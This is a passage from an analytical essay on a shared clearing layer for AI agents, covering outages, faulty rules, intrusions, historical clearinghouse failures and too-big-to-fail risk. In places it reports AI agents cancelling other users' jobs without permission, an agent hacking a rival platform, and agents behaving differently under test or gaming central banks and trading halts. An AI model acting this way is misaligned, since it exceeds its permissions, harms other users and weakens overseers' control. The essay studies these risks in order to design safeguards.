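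The safety lead worked partly because it could rewrite anybody's code. The operator of a clearing layer could reject the legal firm's draft or withhold its fee, but the firm would be unlikely to let the operator rewrite the draft. The safety specification should be easier to carry over, since a clearing layer could publish minimum standards for each kind of job, as long as somebody checked them for gaps.

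*Worse Together* studied a setup closer to a clearing layer, because the agents served different users. But the coordinator received every user's request, which rival firms might refuse to allow. A manufacturer has good reason not to reveal the highest price it would pay or which supplier it is about to drop.

In half the clinic scenarios, the facts about an urgent patient arrived in one call, and GPT-5.6-sol's coordinator beat its separate agents by only 4.0 percentage points. In the other half, the facts were scattered across several calls, and the coordinator's lead grew to 35.7 points. Much of that coordinator's value came from having all the facts, which an operator wouldn't have if members withheld them. Opus 5's coordinator had similar leads in both cases, 12.2 and 14.4 points, because its agents often failed to act on facts they already had.

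Firms could also exaggerate their needs. The coordinator ranked jobs by the deadlines and consequences that users described, and the researchers had written those descriptions to match the jobs' real value. If a layer gave scarce computing time to whoever claimed the most urgent need, every firm would tell its agent to exaggerate. The layer could charge for priority instead, but then the richest firms would get it, even if their jobs weren't the most valuable.

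Total value is also an incomplete measure when the users are rivals. In the computing-budget tests, agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A company might tolerate this interference among its own departments, but a firm would want compensation if a competitor's agent cancelled its job.

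The checkout rule probably carries over best. A clearing layer could block settlement of a job while a message about it was unread, without seeing the message's contents or deciding who was right. The rule wouldn't help with the legal draft, because somebody still has to judge the indemnity clause, and the RAILS tests showed that AI judges struggle when the evidence is thin.

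## When the layer itself stops, errs or is taken over

A clearing layer can fail even if every member pays its debts and every agent does good work. The operator's computers may stop, its software may apply a wrong rule, or an intruder may take control of the layer. Margin doesn't help with any of these, because it covers only what members owe.

### The same hours lost, all at once

Suppose 1,000 pairs of firms each have a direct link between their agents and do one job an hour. If each link is down 0.1% of the time (8.76 hours a year), independently of the others, the pairs lose a total of 8,760 jobs a year. A hub that carried all the jobs and was also down 0.1% of the time would lose the same number, but all in the same 8.76 hours.

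With n links that are each down a fraction p of the time, the average number down at any moment is n × p under both arrangements, which here is one. The variance differs:

*independent links: n × p × (1 − p)*

*one hub: n² × p × (1 − p)*

The hub's variance is 1,000 times greater than that of the independent links. Ten or more of those links would be down together for only about three seconds a year.

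This assumes the hub replaces direct links between agents. If agents still need a direct link to exchange the work and the hub to settle it, the time lost roughly doubles, to 17.5 hours. But a specialist operator may be more reliable than the average firm, and a hub that was down only 0.01% of the time would lose a tenth as many jobs.

Simultaneous failure hurts firms that would otherwise have had an alternative, but makes no difference to two firms that deal only with each other. If the hub and each direct link are down 0.1% of the time, a manufacturer with independent links to two suitable suppliers would be unable to reach either for about 32 seconds a year, compared with 8.76 hours if it reached them through the hub. Losing both could be expensive if a bid for a contract is due within hours, but may cost nothing if the work is due next week.

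A chain of three purchases needs three working links, so failures of independent links would interrupt it for about 26 hours a year, three times as long as failures of the hub would. But when the hub stops, it leaves every chain half-finished at the same moment. In the earlier example, the legal firm might have bought $60 of data and be unable to deliver the $100 draft. One firm in that position can ask its supplier to wait for payment, but if thousands of firms ask at once, many of the suppliers will be short of money too.

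Rerouting can also overload the alternative. Suppose two layers each receive 1,000 jobs an hour and can handle up to 1,300. If one stops and all its customers switch, the other receives 2,000 jobs an hour and can't process 700 of them. Agents that resend failed requests every few seconds would add to the load. A surge of new users can strain an AI service. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* suggests that people leaving ChatGPT in protest at an OpenAI defence agreement may have contributed to a Claude outage.

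If nobody switches, the jobs wait. After a ten-hour stop, the first layer would have 10,000 jobs in its queue and spare capacity for 300 an hour, so it would need about 33 hours to catch up.

### CME's ten-hour halt

CME, the Chicago exchange group, handled an average of more than 26 million derivatives contracts a day in October 2025. At 8.41 p.m. Chicago time on 27 November, Thanksgiving, it told clients that it had halted its futures and options markets. Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) report in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* that the cooling had failed at the data centre that houses CME's computers, and that the temperature inside had passed 38°C. Trading stopped for more than ten hours.

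CME had sold the data centre to CyrusOne in 2016 and rented space in it. Staff and contractors there had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, according to The Star's *CME data centre outage caused by human error* (2025). Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reports that CyrusOne first told clients about emerging problems at 4.19 that morning.

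CME also had a backup site near New York but decided not to switch to it because it expected a short outage, based on the information it had. It kept assuring clients that a fix was near. The data centre has since added backup cooling, according to Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025). That should help if the same fault recurs, but it doesn't determine when CME should stop waiting for a repair and switch sites.

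ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported that some business moved to other platforms and that the gap between buying and selling prices for gold briefly widened sharply. But a broker's head of clearing told Doherty and colleagues that the main futures products had few alternative venues. Even after the restart, some market makers held back until they were sure the fault had gone. The damage would probably have been worse on a busier day.

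The halt stopped trading but not all clearing of existing contracts. Bursa Malaysia, whose derivatives trade on CME's platform, announced that trading would not resume that day but that settlement of its contracts had continued as normal. *CME Outage is ‘True Black Swan’* (Basar, 2025) reproduces the announcement.

CME's clearinghouse had eight hours and 31 minutes of outages in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Risk.net article *CME outages hit eight-year high in Q4*. That is shorter than the trading halt, so clearing was probably available for at least part of the night. In all of 2025, the clearinghouse had seven outages totalling 16 hours and 50 minutes, which is about 0.19% of the year and nearly twice the downtime of the imaginary hub. WatersTechnology's *CME’s Duffy addresses outages as exchanges push toward 24/7 trading* (2026) lists two more major CME outages, on 27 January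 and 25 February 2026.

A clearing layer for agents should also keep introducing agents separate from settling their debts. If the part that introduces agents stops, they can't take on new jobs through the layer, but the layer can still settle their existing debts. It is more dangerous if settlement stops while agents carry on working, because a layer that normally settles $1 million an hour will have $10 million of unsettled debts after ten hours. The layer therefore needs a way to stop new jobs when it can't settle existing debts.

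Restarting would also be harder than it was for CME. The TRADE's *CME Group markets remain halted* (2025) reports that orders valid only for 28 November stayed cancelled after the markets reopened. Cancelling them was simple because nobody had yet acted on them. The layer's operator can't cancel a half-written contract as easily, because the drafting firm has already spent money on it.

### Three AI services in one morning

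On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed during the same few hours. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, notes that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to go down at once. Anthropic's errors began at about 13:23 UTC, xAI's at 13:30 and OpenAI's shortly before 15:00 (CircleID, *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*). The outages affected the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, as well as the Claude API, through which other companies' software uses the model. Grok was down longest, for three hours and 37 minutes (eWeek, *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*).

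Switching between models from the same company might not have helped, since ITPro lists Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 among the models with errors. Switching to another company's models was also difficult.

Nobody has shown that the three failures had a common cause. OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and the largest cloud companies reported no major incidents at the time. A coincidence is more plausible if outages are frequent. If each service independently had one three-hour outage a month, all three would be down together about once every 1,600 years. With ten such outages a month each, this would happen about once every 20 months, because the frequency rises with the cube of the number of outages. Users leaving the first two services could also have added to the load on the third, though OpenAI didn't mention this in its explanation.

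An earlier Claude outage offers more encouraging evidence about backups. On 2 June 2026, company systems that used Anthropic's API received error messages (Thoughtworks, 2026). But customers who reached Claude through Google's or Amazon's cloud kept their service, according to a statement quoted by TechRound. Using the same family of models through a different operator was enough to avoid this fault.

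If the model that runs a clearing layer's verifiers became unavailable, the layer couldn't judge new work. It could still pay for work it had already approved, provided the ledger and payment system ran without a language model. Davidovic and Tourpe's division between agents and settlement would ensure this.

### One wrong rule in 3,000 settlements

An outage is at least obvious. A layer that applies a wrong rule keeps running, and each decision may look normal.

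Suppose a clearing layer settles 5,000 jobs a day at $100 each. If work arrives late, the seller gets half the fee and the buyer gets the rest back. An update makes the software read some delivery times in the wrong time zone, so it treats 500 punctual jobs a day as late. Each day, buyers receive $25,000 that should have gone to sellers. The operator finds the mistake after six days, when sellers have been underpaid by $150,000 across 3,000 jobs.

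With a 24-hour appeal window, like the one in the RAILS example, the operator can cancel the last day's $25,000 of refunds. The other $125,000 has gone. In general, if an error lasts T days and the window lasts W days, the amount already paid out is

*$25,000 × (T − W)*

when T is greater than W. The operator therefore has to detect mistakes quickly or hold payments for longer. Small mistakes could easily last longer than large ones, because a seller may not bother to appeal over $50 and the buyers have little reason to complain about an unexpected refund.

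The operator could recover most of the money by charging the buyers in later settlements, if its rules allow this. It would have to recalculate six days of balances, because netting has combined the mistaken refunds with everything else that members owed. Some buyers may have left or emptied their accounts. The operator's own capital ought to cover any money it can't recover from them, since no member caused the loss, but the rules would have to specify this in advance.

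The false lateness also enters the sellers' reliability records. If the layer then raises their stakes from $40 to $60 a job, some sellers will have to take fewer jobs. Buyers may choose competitors with better scores. The operator can correct the scores in minutes, but the sellers won't get back the jobs they lost.

| Result of the wrong rule | What the operator can reverse |
|---|---|
| Refund still inside the appeal window | All of it |
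| Refund to a buyer that is still a member | Usually all, through later settlements |
| Refund to a buyer that has left | Only what it can recover through a legal claim |
| Reliability score | The score, but not the choices buyers made because of it |
| Extra stake | The money, but not the work the seller turned down |
| Default declared because a seller couldn't pay the extra stake | The declaration, though customers may not return |
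| Contract signed after the layer wrongly approved a draft | Nothing, unless the other party agrees |

### Attacks on shared systems

On 31 January 2023, the software company ION announced an attack on its cleared derivatives business. Many brokers relied on its software to process and settle their trades. The attack used ransomware, which locks a victim's systems until the victim pays. The attack affected 42 of ION's clients, and Insurance Journal (2023) reported that it had been linked to the Russian gang LockBit.

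In *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson* (2023), Johnson, a commissioner at the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, describes the effects. Deal matching stopped, brokers had to process trades by hand, and they fell behind in reconciling their records. Some clearing members couldn't send the regulator timely and accurate data, so the CFTC delayed its weekly report on traders' positions and was still catching up more than a month later.

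The attackers had not targeted the CFTC or any of its registrants, which include clearinghouses. ION had become a hub simply because so many brokers bought its software. Members of several rival clearing layers could similarly depend on one wallet provider or hosting company, so counting the layers would overstate how independent they were.

ION's clients knew something was wrong, but an intruder who kept a clearing layer running could go unnoticed and do more harm by approving jobs nobody had done, redirecting payments or lowering a competitor's reliability score. The members' agents would probably follow these decisions, because their principals had told them to trust the layer. Reid and colleagues list the capture of shared infrastructure by groups of agents among the dangers of multi-agent systems. Members could disconnect from a captured layer but couldn't repair it.

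The intruder might be an AI agent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 report in *The Times* headlined "OpenAI: Rogue AI agent hacked rival platform by itself". A clearing layer would be especially exposed to such an attack because it has to give accounts to thousands of outside agents and read the evidence they submit.

### Backups that share a fault

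Each defence works against some of these failures and not others.

| Defence | Outage | Wrong rule | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup site with the same software | Helps, if the operator switches | Repeats the error | May have the same weakness |
| Second operator | Helps, if it has room | Helps, if its rules and models differ | Helps, unless both use the same supplier |
| Independently written software | Helps, if it can take over | Can reveal the error | Can reveal false decisions |
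| Offline rules for agents | Let some work continue | Don't help | Let members disconnect |
| Delayed finality | Doesn't help | Helps, if someone notices in time | Helps, if someone notices in time |

A backup site is useful only if somebody decides to use it. In an industry exercise run by SIFMA (2024), the US securities trade association, 98% of firms had recovery plans for their critical outside suppliers, and 75% had previously lost such a supplier. CME had a plan too, but was misled by an estimate of how long the repair would take. An operator could remove some of the judgement by setting a time limit. For example, if moving to the backup takes three hours, the operator could wait three hours for a repair and then move. It would be down for at most six hours, and never for more than twice as long as with the best decision. This rule doesn't require anyone to estimate the repair time.

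Copies fail together more often than their individual records suggest. If two systems are each down 0.1% of the time, and a fraction c of each system's failures comes from faults that hit both, then the share of the time when both are down is about

*c × 0.001 + (1 − c)² × 0.001²*

| Share of failures that hit both systems | Time both are down each year |
|---|---|
| None | 32 seconds |
| 1% | about 6 minutes |
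| 10% | about 53 minutes |
| All | 8.76 hours |

Even a 10% share makes the pair about 100 times less reliable than two independent systems. A second data centre can take over if the first overheats, but if it runs the same software, it will make the same time-zone errors. Similarly, customers who used Claude through Amazon in June avoided Anthropic's outage, but two copies of a model will tend to misunderstand the same clause in a contract, so their agreement is weak evidence that they have read it correctly.

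A second operator might not use a different model either. If two operators each chose a model provider at random, weighted by the market shares that Trout and colleagues report, they would choose the same one at least 21% of the time. The second operator would also need a lot of idle capacity, enough for 2,000 jobs an hour in the earlier example instead of 1,300. Without an up-to-date copy of the first operator's records, it could take on new jobs but couldn't settle the old ones.

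A second version of the software, written independently, gives more protection because two teams are less likely to make the same programming mistake. The layer could run both versions and hold any payment on which they disagreed. People would have to review these cases, since a disagreement wouldn't show which version was wrong. If the versions disagreed on 1% of 5,000 daily jobs, there would be 50 cases to review each day. This check would have caught the time-zone error on the first day if only one team had made it. But if the operator's written rule was wrong, both teams could follow it correctly and get the same wrong answer.

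### Finishing jobs and delaying payment

Agents need instructions they can follow when the layer stops. They could finish jobs whose fees are already in escrow, sign records to submit later and accept new work only up to a small limit. If each pair of agents could owe $200 directly, an agent with four counterparties would risk at most $800. But 10,000 such agents form 20,000 pairs, so together they could owe $4 million without netting or a guarantee. The looser rules might also give someone a reason to cut off access to the layer.

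Firms would have to practise working this way. ION's clients could process trades by hand, though slowly, because their staff understood the work. A firm that had handed its purchasing to agents might have nobody who knew what each supplier was waiting for.

Delaying final payment costs money even when nothing goes wrong. A layer that settles $500,000 a day would hold $500,000 with a one-day delay and $3.5 million with a seven-day delay. If idle money costs 8% a year, the extra six days cost $240,000 annually. In the time-zone example, those six days would have kept $125,000 recoverable, so the longer delay would pay for itself only if such errors happened about twice a year and the operator could not recover any of the money another way.

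Delaying only the refunds would be much cheaper. If 5% of jobs are normally late, refunds come to $12,500 a day, and holding them for six more days costs about $6,000 a year. The delay would have caught all the wrong refunds, but it wouldn't stop wrong payments under a rule that paid sellers for bad work.

If the layer holds the money itself, a longer delay also makes it more attractive to thieves, since an intruder could take up to seven days of fees instead of one. Leaving the money with a separate escrow service, as RAILS does, reduces this danger. The service could refuse payments to unfamiliar accounts or limit how much it pays out per hour, but only if it checks the layer's instructions before carrying them out.

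## Whether the layer becomes too important to fail

An institution is too important to fail if stopping it would do so much damage that a government would pay to keep it running, even after promising not to. A clearing layer could reach this point without anybody planning it, simply by being cheap and useful.

### How alternatives disappear

Netting draws firms towards the layer that most of their partners already use. As firms move there, the older ways of dealing become more expensive for those that remain. Suppose 1,000 firms share a service for trading directly with each other, with standard contracts and people who settle disputes, at a fixed cost of $1 million a year, or $1,000 each. Once 900 of them have moved to a central layer, the other 100 have to pay $10,000 each, so they will probably move too. No firm has a reason to fund the old service alone, even though all 1,000 would want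 it back if the layer failed.

The damage from a failure also grows faster than the layer does. If a layer with n members stops, and the alternatives can take on q new members a day, the last member waits n/q days and the average member waits half that. The total number of days of business that members lose is

*n² / (2q)*

The table assumes that alternatives can take on 200 firms a day and that a firm loses $500 for each day it waits.

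| Members | Longest wait | Days of business lost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 days | 2,500 | $1.25 million |
| 10,000 | 50 days | 250,000 | $125 million |

If the layer had ten times as many members, its failure would cause 100 times the loss, or $125 million instead of $1.25 million. A government asked for $50 million to save the layer could easily refuse if it were the smaller one, but not if it were the larger one. If the alternatives shrank until they could take on only 100 firms a day, the larger loss would double to $250 million.

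### When the rules require clearing

A rule will soon add to this pull in the market for US government debt. In December 2023, the SEC, the US securities regulator, adopted rules that make Treasury clearinghouses require their direct members to clear all eligible trades. The SEC's *Treasury Clearing Implementation* page gives the current dates as 31 December 2026 for purchases and sales, and 30 June 2027 for repos (short-term loans secured on Treasuries). Both are a year later than first planned. On 30 October 2026, the SEC exempted some repos between foreign firms or between affiliates, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Narrows Treasury Clearing Scope for Some Foreign and Affiliate Repos* (2026).

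Firms began moving to central clearing well before the deadlines. The main Treasury clearinghouse, FICC, lets members bring in clients through a sponsored service. The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's *Central Clearing Implementation* (2026) shows that repo volume in this service rose from $1.113 trillion at the end of 2023 to $2.856 trillion at the end of 2025. Money market funds now clear more than $1.2 trillion this way, over 55% of their Treasury repos. The funds had also been growing, so the rule doesn't explain all of the increase.

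The SEC has approved two rivals to FICC, run by CME and ICE. But Pielichata (2025), in *CME faces battle for clients after Treasuries clearing approval*, reported that some members weren't ready to commit to CME's 2026 start date, while FICC was improving its own services. Contracts are another obstacle. In most cleared repos, the firm that makes the trade also clears it for the client, and the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee warns that each of these relationships needs its own agreement, which can take months or years to negotiate. An approved rival is therefore of little use in an emergency to a firm that hasn't already signed up.

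A clearing requirement also needs an exception for when clearing is unavailable, or one clearinghouse outage could stop the whole market. SEC staff have said that firms may still trade directly in some cases when a clearing agency can't accept trades, according to a statement in Markets Media's *SEC Updates on Work Toward Treasury Clearing* (2026).

No law requires AI agents to use a clearing layer, but a private rule could have much the same effect. A large marketplace might list only agents that belong to the layer, or an insurer might refuse to cover jobs settled anywhere else. Either rule might lack an exception for outages.

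### Paris, 1974

Clearinghouse failures are rare. Bignon and Vuillemey (2017), in *The Failure of a Clearinghouse*, know of only three: Paris in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987. They reconstructed the Paris failure from French archives.

The Caisse de Liquidation cleared every trade on the Paris Commodity Exchange, where the busiest market was in sugar futures. Between November 1973 and November 1974, the price of sugar rose from 1,300 to 8,100 francs a ton, and private investors rushed in to bet that it would keep rising. About 600 of them traded through one broker, Nataf, whose share of all open positions grew from roughly 30% to 56% within a few weeks.

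Prices began to fall on 21 November and were down 21% by 2 December. Many investors stopped answering margin calls. Some had no cash, and some hadn't known they could be asked for more money. The exchange also limited how far prices could fall in a day, so investors who wanted to sell couldn't find buyers at the permitted price. By 25 November, Nataf's account with the Caisse was overdrawn. The government suspended trading on 3 December, and the market did not reopen until January 1976, with a new clearinghouse.

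Low margins don't seem to have been the problem. The Caisse collected about 10% of the sugar price in margin, compared with 2% in London, and raised its requirements as prices rose. It could have charged Nataf extra for its huge position, but it never used this power against any broker.

Bignon and Vuillemey's most important evidence is how the Caisse acted once Nataf was in trouble. It delayed declaring Nataf in default while still registering its new trades. It then called for the market to close because, under its reading of the exchange's rules, existing contracts would then settle well above the market price. This would have shifted margin calls from Nataf to solvent members. France's highest administrative court later rejected the Caisse's reading of the rules. Finally, the Caisse turned down an offer from sugar professionals to buy Nataf's whole position, which would have let the market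 reopen immediately.

All four decisions make sense for a company that can't lose more than its own capital. Suppose an operator has $5 million, and selling a failed member's position today would lose $20 million more than the member's collateral covers. If the operator waits, there is an even chance that prices recover and nobody loses anything; otherwise, the loss grows to $60 million.

| Average loss, $ million | Sell today | Wait |
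|---|---|---|
| Operator | 5 | 2.5 |
| Everyone else | 15 | 27.5 |
| Total | 20 | 30 |

Waiting costs $10 million more on average, but it halves the operator's own expected loss. Economists call this risk-shifting.

The delay is the weakest of the four pieces of evidence. The Caisse had often tolerated short overdrafts because margin payments depended on the telephone and the post, and the price limits would have made Nataf's position hard to sell anyway. The rejected offer is much harder to explain innocently, because by then the Caisse had a buyer.

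The Caisse had no right to call on its surviving members for more money, so its shareholders took the losses up to the value of their investment. The firms and investors on the other side of Nataf's trades had to wait while everyone argued about the settlement price. Investors and brokers fought each other over the losses in at least 44 court cases.

### Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong

The Kuala Lumpur Commodity Clearing House failed after brokers defaulted on palm oil contracts. An official task force investigated, mainly to propose reforms to the exchange. Nobody has traced who finally bore the losses in nearly as much detail as for Paris.

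The stock market crash of October 1987 left the Hong Kong Futures Guarantee Corporation, which guaranteed futures on the city's main share index, unable to pay what it owed. The government intervened because officials feared that the corporation's collapse would permanently close the futures exchange and damage the stock market, the currency and Hong Kong's standing as a financial centre.

They put together a loan of HK$2 billion over the weekend of 24 and 25 October. According to a report published by the SFC, Hong Kong's securities regulator, the government's Exchange Fund lent HK$1 billion, brokers and members of the exchange lent HK$0.5 billion, and the corporation's seven shareholders lent the other HK$0.5 billion. The shareholders included Barclays, HSBC's predecessor and a subsidiary of Chase Manhattan. When the loan looked too small, the government announced a further HK$2 billion,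 half from the Exchange Fund and half from three banks, according to *Hong Kong stock market and exchange rate* (1988), a British government file.

The corporation drew slightly less than HK$2 billion in the end. According to a paper for Hong Kong's Provisional Legislative Council, the repayments came from a special levy on the futures and stock exchanges and from money recovered from traders who had defaulted. People who bought shares years later therefore helped to pay for a failure in a different market. The shareholders had lent money at market-related interest rates rather than absorbing a loss. When David Li asked whether the government could have pressed them to contribute more, the financial secretary replied that the job had been to find a swift solution.

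Each day of argument would have hurt the rest of the city more than it hurt the corporation's shareholders, and this imbalance gives bargaining power to an institution that is too important to fail.

### Lending and resolution today

Governments now have better tools than Hong Kong had in 1987. A clearinghouse that is solvent but short of cash can sometimes borrow from a central bank. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allows the Federal Reserve to lend to clearinghouses that regulators have designated systemically important, but only in unusual or exigent circumstances and when they can't get adequate credit elsewhere. Eurex Clearing in Germany and LCH SA in France hold banking licences, which give them more routine access to central bank credit. A loan can cover a temporary shortage of cash but not losses, because the clearinghouse has to pay it back.

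If the clearinghouse has lost money, it turns to a recovery plan written in advance. The plan sets out how it would restore its finances once the default waterfall runs low, mostly by calling on members for money or cutting their gains. If the plan fails or carrying it out would do too much harm, a public authority can take over to keep clearing going, a process called resolution. Under EU rules that entered into force in February 2021, the authority can replace the managers, share out the remaining losses, wipe out the shareholders, and sell the business or move it to a temporary new company. The Bank of England gained similar powers under a 2023 act.

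Somebody still has to pay, and the members may have little left by then. In 2024, the FSB set a standard for clearinghouses that matter to more than one country, under which authorities should have money and tools available specifically for resolution. Countries can combine several options:

- bonds that absorb losses when the authority steps in
- a resolution fund paid for in advance
- insurance, or contracts with outside firms that promise support
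- extra cash calls on members, or further cuts to their gains
- shares in the clearinghouse that take the first losses in resolution.

Bonds and funds cost money every year but are available in a crisis, while cash calls cost nothing in advance. Members might fail to pay the calls, so a country that relied mainly on them would have a cheap standard that could prove worthless after several large members failed together.

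The Paris case supports early intervention, because the Caisse's managers were blocking deals that would have helped everyone else. But in the published version of *The Failure of a Clearinghouse*, Bignon and Vuillemey (2020) also found new conflicts of interest once supervisors could decide how to restructure the failed company's debts. Clear rules about when an authority steps in and who pays would leave less room to bargain, both for the authority and for everyone negotiating with it.

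### Whether expecting a rescue encourages risk

An operator that expects a rescue has a reason to charge too little margin, because lower margin attracts more trading and fees in good years and someone else covers the losses in a bad one. This tendency to take more risk when others will bear the cost is called moral hazard.

An earlier version of *The Failure of a Clearinghouse* found no lenient risk management at the Paris Caisse during the sugar boom. The distortions appeared only when a large member neared failure. The Caisse's shareholders also seem to have worried about its safety. Its share price rose by an average of 2.3% more than expected in the five days after a margin increase, even though higher margins tend to reduce trading and therefore fees. If shareholders had thought failure impossible, they should have disliked the increases.

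But the Caisse's shareholders behaved as though they could lose their money, and they were right, so their case is little evidence of how an operator that does expect a rescue would behave. Bignon and Vuillemey think modern clearinghouses have arguably become too big to fail, which would make both forms of risk-taking more attractive.

The usual reply is that members now bear losses before taxpayers do. They pay into the default fund and can be asked for more if it runs out, so they have a reason to insist on sensible margins. Bignon and Vuillemey agree that sharing losses with surviving members reduces an operator's temptation to gamble. They would also give more say to firms that use the market to protect their business, such as sugar producers, because those firms lose most if the market closes.

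This works only if the members can afford the losses. Pirrong points out that clearinghouses are most likely to need their default funds during severe financial turmoil, when the big banks that supply the money are weakest. A government might then avoid rescuing the clearinghouse but end up rescuing its members. Members also have unequal influence. When FICC proposed a new fund to protect itself against members' bankruptcies, smaller brokers complained that they would be paying for the largest ones, according to Law360's *Treasury Clearinghouse's Stress Fund Delayed By SEC Review*.

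Member funding therefore probably restrains an operator when failures are ordinary, but it would restrain the operator much less in a clearing layer where one faulty AI model could weaken most members at once.

Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, doubts that any promise to refuse a rescue is credible. Central banks must decide so quickly and with so little information that they can't easily tell a firm that is short of cash from one that is bankrupt. AI agents could make this worse by learning how a central bank reacts and arranging their positions so that it has to help. Central banks have traditionally kept people guessing about whether they would step in. Brunnermeier expects AI to work out any hidden pattern, so that only a genuinely random choice within announced limits would remain unpredictable.

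### Dependence and the off switch

Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, wrote the paper for the August 2026 Jackson Hole symposium, an annual meeting of central bankers. Brunnermeier deliberately examines an extreme scenario and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh these risks.

The scenario rests on what Brunnermeier calls asymmetric understanding. In an ordinary market, one trader may know something that another doesn't, but both can understand it once someone reveals it. Under asymmetric understanding, an AI agent can predict how people will respond, while people's best account of the agent keeps misleading them. Brunnermeier's example is the 2016 Go match in which AlphaGo made a move that professional commentators took for a mistake. The asymmetry disappeared when they later worked out the move's purpose. A central bank in a crisis might not have time to work out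 what had happened.

People can rely on things they don't fully understand. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it worked, because trials could show that its effects were stable. Brunnermeier argues that agents are harder to trust in this way, because they can behave differently when tested.

Dependence on AI then reinforces itself. As people hand more work to AI, its developers learn more from them and improve it, so people hand over still more. Markets full of AI agents also become harder for people to follow, which gives them another reason to delegate. People also lose the skills they stop using, as those who navigate by GPS have.

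This is why Brunnermeier calls the "kill switch" for AI trading partly an illusion. Switching the AI off suddenly would cut firms off from trades that protect them, set off margin calls and remove the programs that supply most of the market's buying and selling. Human traders couldn't fill the gap, just as cash couldn't replace electronic payments overnight, so a regulator might have the switch but be unable to use it. Temporary trading halts have worked well in past crashes, but AI traders could learn to trigger them to shut out rivals.

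Brunnermeier's main remedy is separate markets, one for fast AI-dominated trading and one for slow, simple orders. If the AI market malfunctioned, the human one would carry on, and the regulator could let essential business cross into it. This would make a threat to switch off the AI market believable. The human market would also keep people in practice at trading. The drawback is that both markets would have fewer buyers and sellers on normal days. Brunnermeier leaves open how best to divide them. This is a difficult question because he also expects many traders to be people working closely with AI, and a person who types in whatever an AI recommends would bring the AI market's behaviour into the human one.

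An off switch should be easier to use on agents' jobs than on financial trades. A contract due on Friday can usually wait a few hours, but a bank that loses its protection against interest rate changes is exposed immediately. The human fallback would be expensive, though. Suppose a layer handles 10,000 jobs a day at $100 each, and people could do the same work for $300 a job. Sending people 5% of the jobs all year, to keep them in practice, would cost an extra $100,000 a day, or $25 million over 250 working days. If they could double their output in an emergency, they would cover a tenth of the jobs. If the most urgent tenth accounted for half of the $125 million loss in the earlier example, the fallback would save $62.5 million per failure, so it would pay for itself only if the layer failed more than once every two and a half years. For most jobs, a second automated service would be better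 value, as long as it used a different model.

Brunnermeier also wants firms to be able to switch cheaply between AI companies, and back to older models. Central banks would run a stress test in which a widely used model fails, falls under someone else's control or is suddenly withdrawn. Banks would have to show that they could move to a rival model or an earlier version and keep critical services running.

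### What a rescuer could not lend

A clearing layer can be too important to fail even if it guarantees nothing. If it only judges, nets and pays, it owes nobody for failed jobs, so a rescue might need very little money. Suppose the layer costs $20 million a year to run and its members need 50 days to leave. Keeping it open for those 50 days would cost about $2.7 million, compared with $125 million in losses if it closed. A government would almost certainly pay, and the operator would know this.

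The operator could hold that money itself. International standards require clearinghouses and payment systems to hold at least six months of operating expenses in liquid assets. For this layer, that would be $10 million, which is plenty for an orderly exit if the members can leave in 50 days.

Money is much less useful if the layer has lost the ability to do its job.

| What the layer has lost | Who could replace it | What has to exist beforehand |
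|---|---|---|
| Cash | A central bank or other lender | Legal permission and good collateral |
| Records of unfinished jobs | Members and the escrow service | Signed copies in a common format |
| Judgements on finished work | Another panel of verifiers | Written criteria and access to the evidence |
| Computing capacity | Another provider | A reservation, paid for in advance |
| Agents' reliability records | Nobody, quickly | Copies that other layers accept |

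In Hong Kong, everyone could use the contracts and the share index to calculate what each trader owed, and only the money to pay it was missing. If a clearing layer lost its records, a central bank wouldn't know whom to pay. It could cover every seller's claim, which would reward sellers that had done bad work, or pay nobody until people had examined the jobs. If each job took an hour to examine, 30,000 unfinished jobs would take 100 reviewers 300 hours each, or nearly eight working weeks.

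An authority that took over the operator could face a similar problem. It could replace the managers in a day, but AI companies and cloud providers might have contracts that let them stop supplying the operator when it changed hands. Without the models, the operator couldn't judge anything. It should get its suppliers to agree in advance to continue service during a resolution.

### Testing whether members could leave

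The most useful single measure of whether a layer has become too important to fail is the number of days its members need to move elsewhere. An operator could measure this by picking 100 members at random each year and having them send real jobs through another service for a week. It would count the time from when it notified each member to when that member settled its first job elsewhere. Asking members whether they have a plan wouldn't show how long they would take to move. The operator would also need to keep the test date unpredictable, because otherwise members could prepare for the test instead of for a failure.

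The slowest members matter more than the average. If most firms moved in two days but some needed 40 because they had no contract with another service, the slow firms would ask for a rescue. A small test would also miss congestion. If alternative services can take on 200 firms a day, they could absorb 100 in an afternoon, but 10,000 would take 50 days. The operator therefore has to measure the alternatives' capacity separately.

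Four measurements would give a reasonable picture:

| Test | Possible target |
|---|---|
| Time for the slowest 5% of sampled members to settle a job elsewhere | Under 5 days |
| Time for alternatives to take on every member | Under 10 days |
| Share of unfinished jobs that another service can reconstruct from members' copies | At least 99% |
| Share of old cases on which another panel reaches the same verdict from the same evidence | As high as when the operator's own panel repeats them |

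The targets are illustrative and should depend on what the agents do. Five days is comfortable for agents that draft legal documents but far too long for agents that order hospital supplies.

To take on all 10,000 members in 10 days, the alternatives would have to accept 1,000 a day instead of 200. By the earlier formula, this would cut the loss from $125 million to $25 million. The cheapest way to reach that rate is probably for members to sign contracts with a second service and have their identities verified before anything goes wrong, since the experience with Treasuries suggests that paperwork can take longer than technical work. Members could also send a small share of their normal business through the second service. They would lose some netting, but the service would have customers and a reason to stay open.

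## How the coordinator would be supervised

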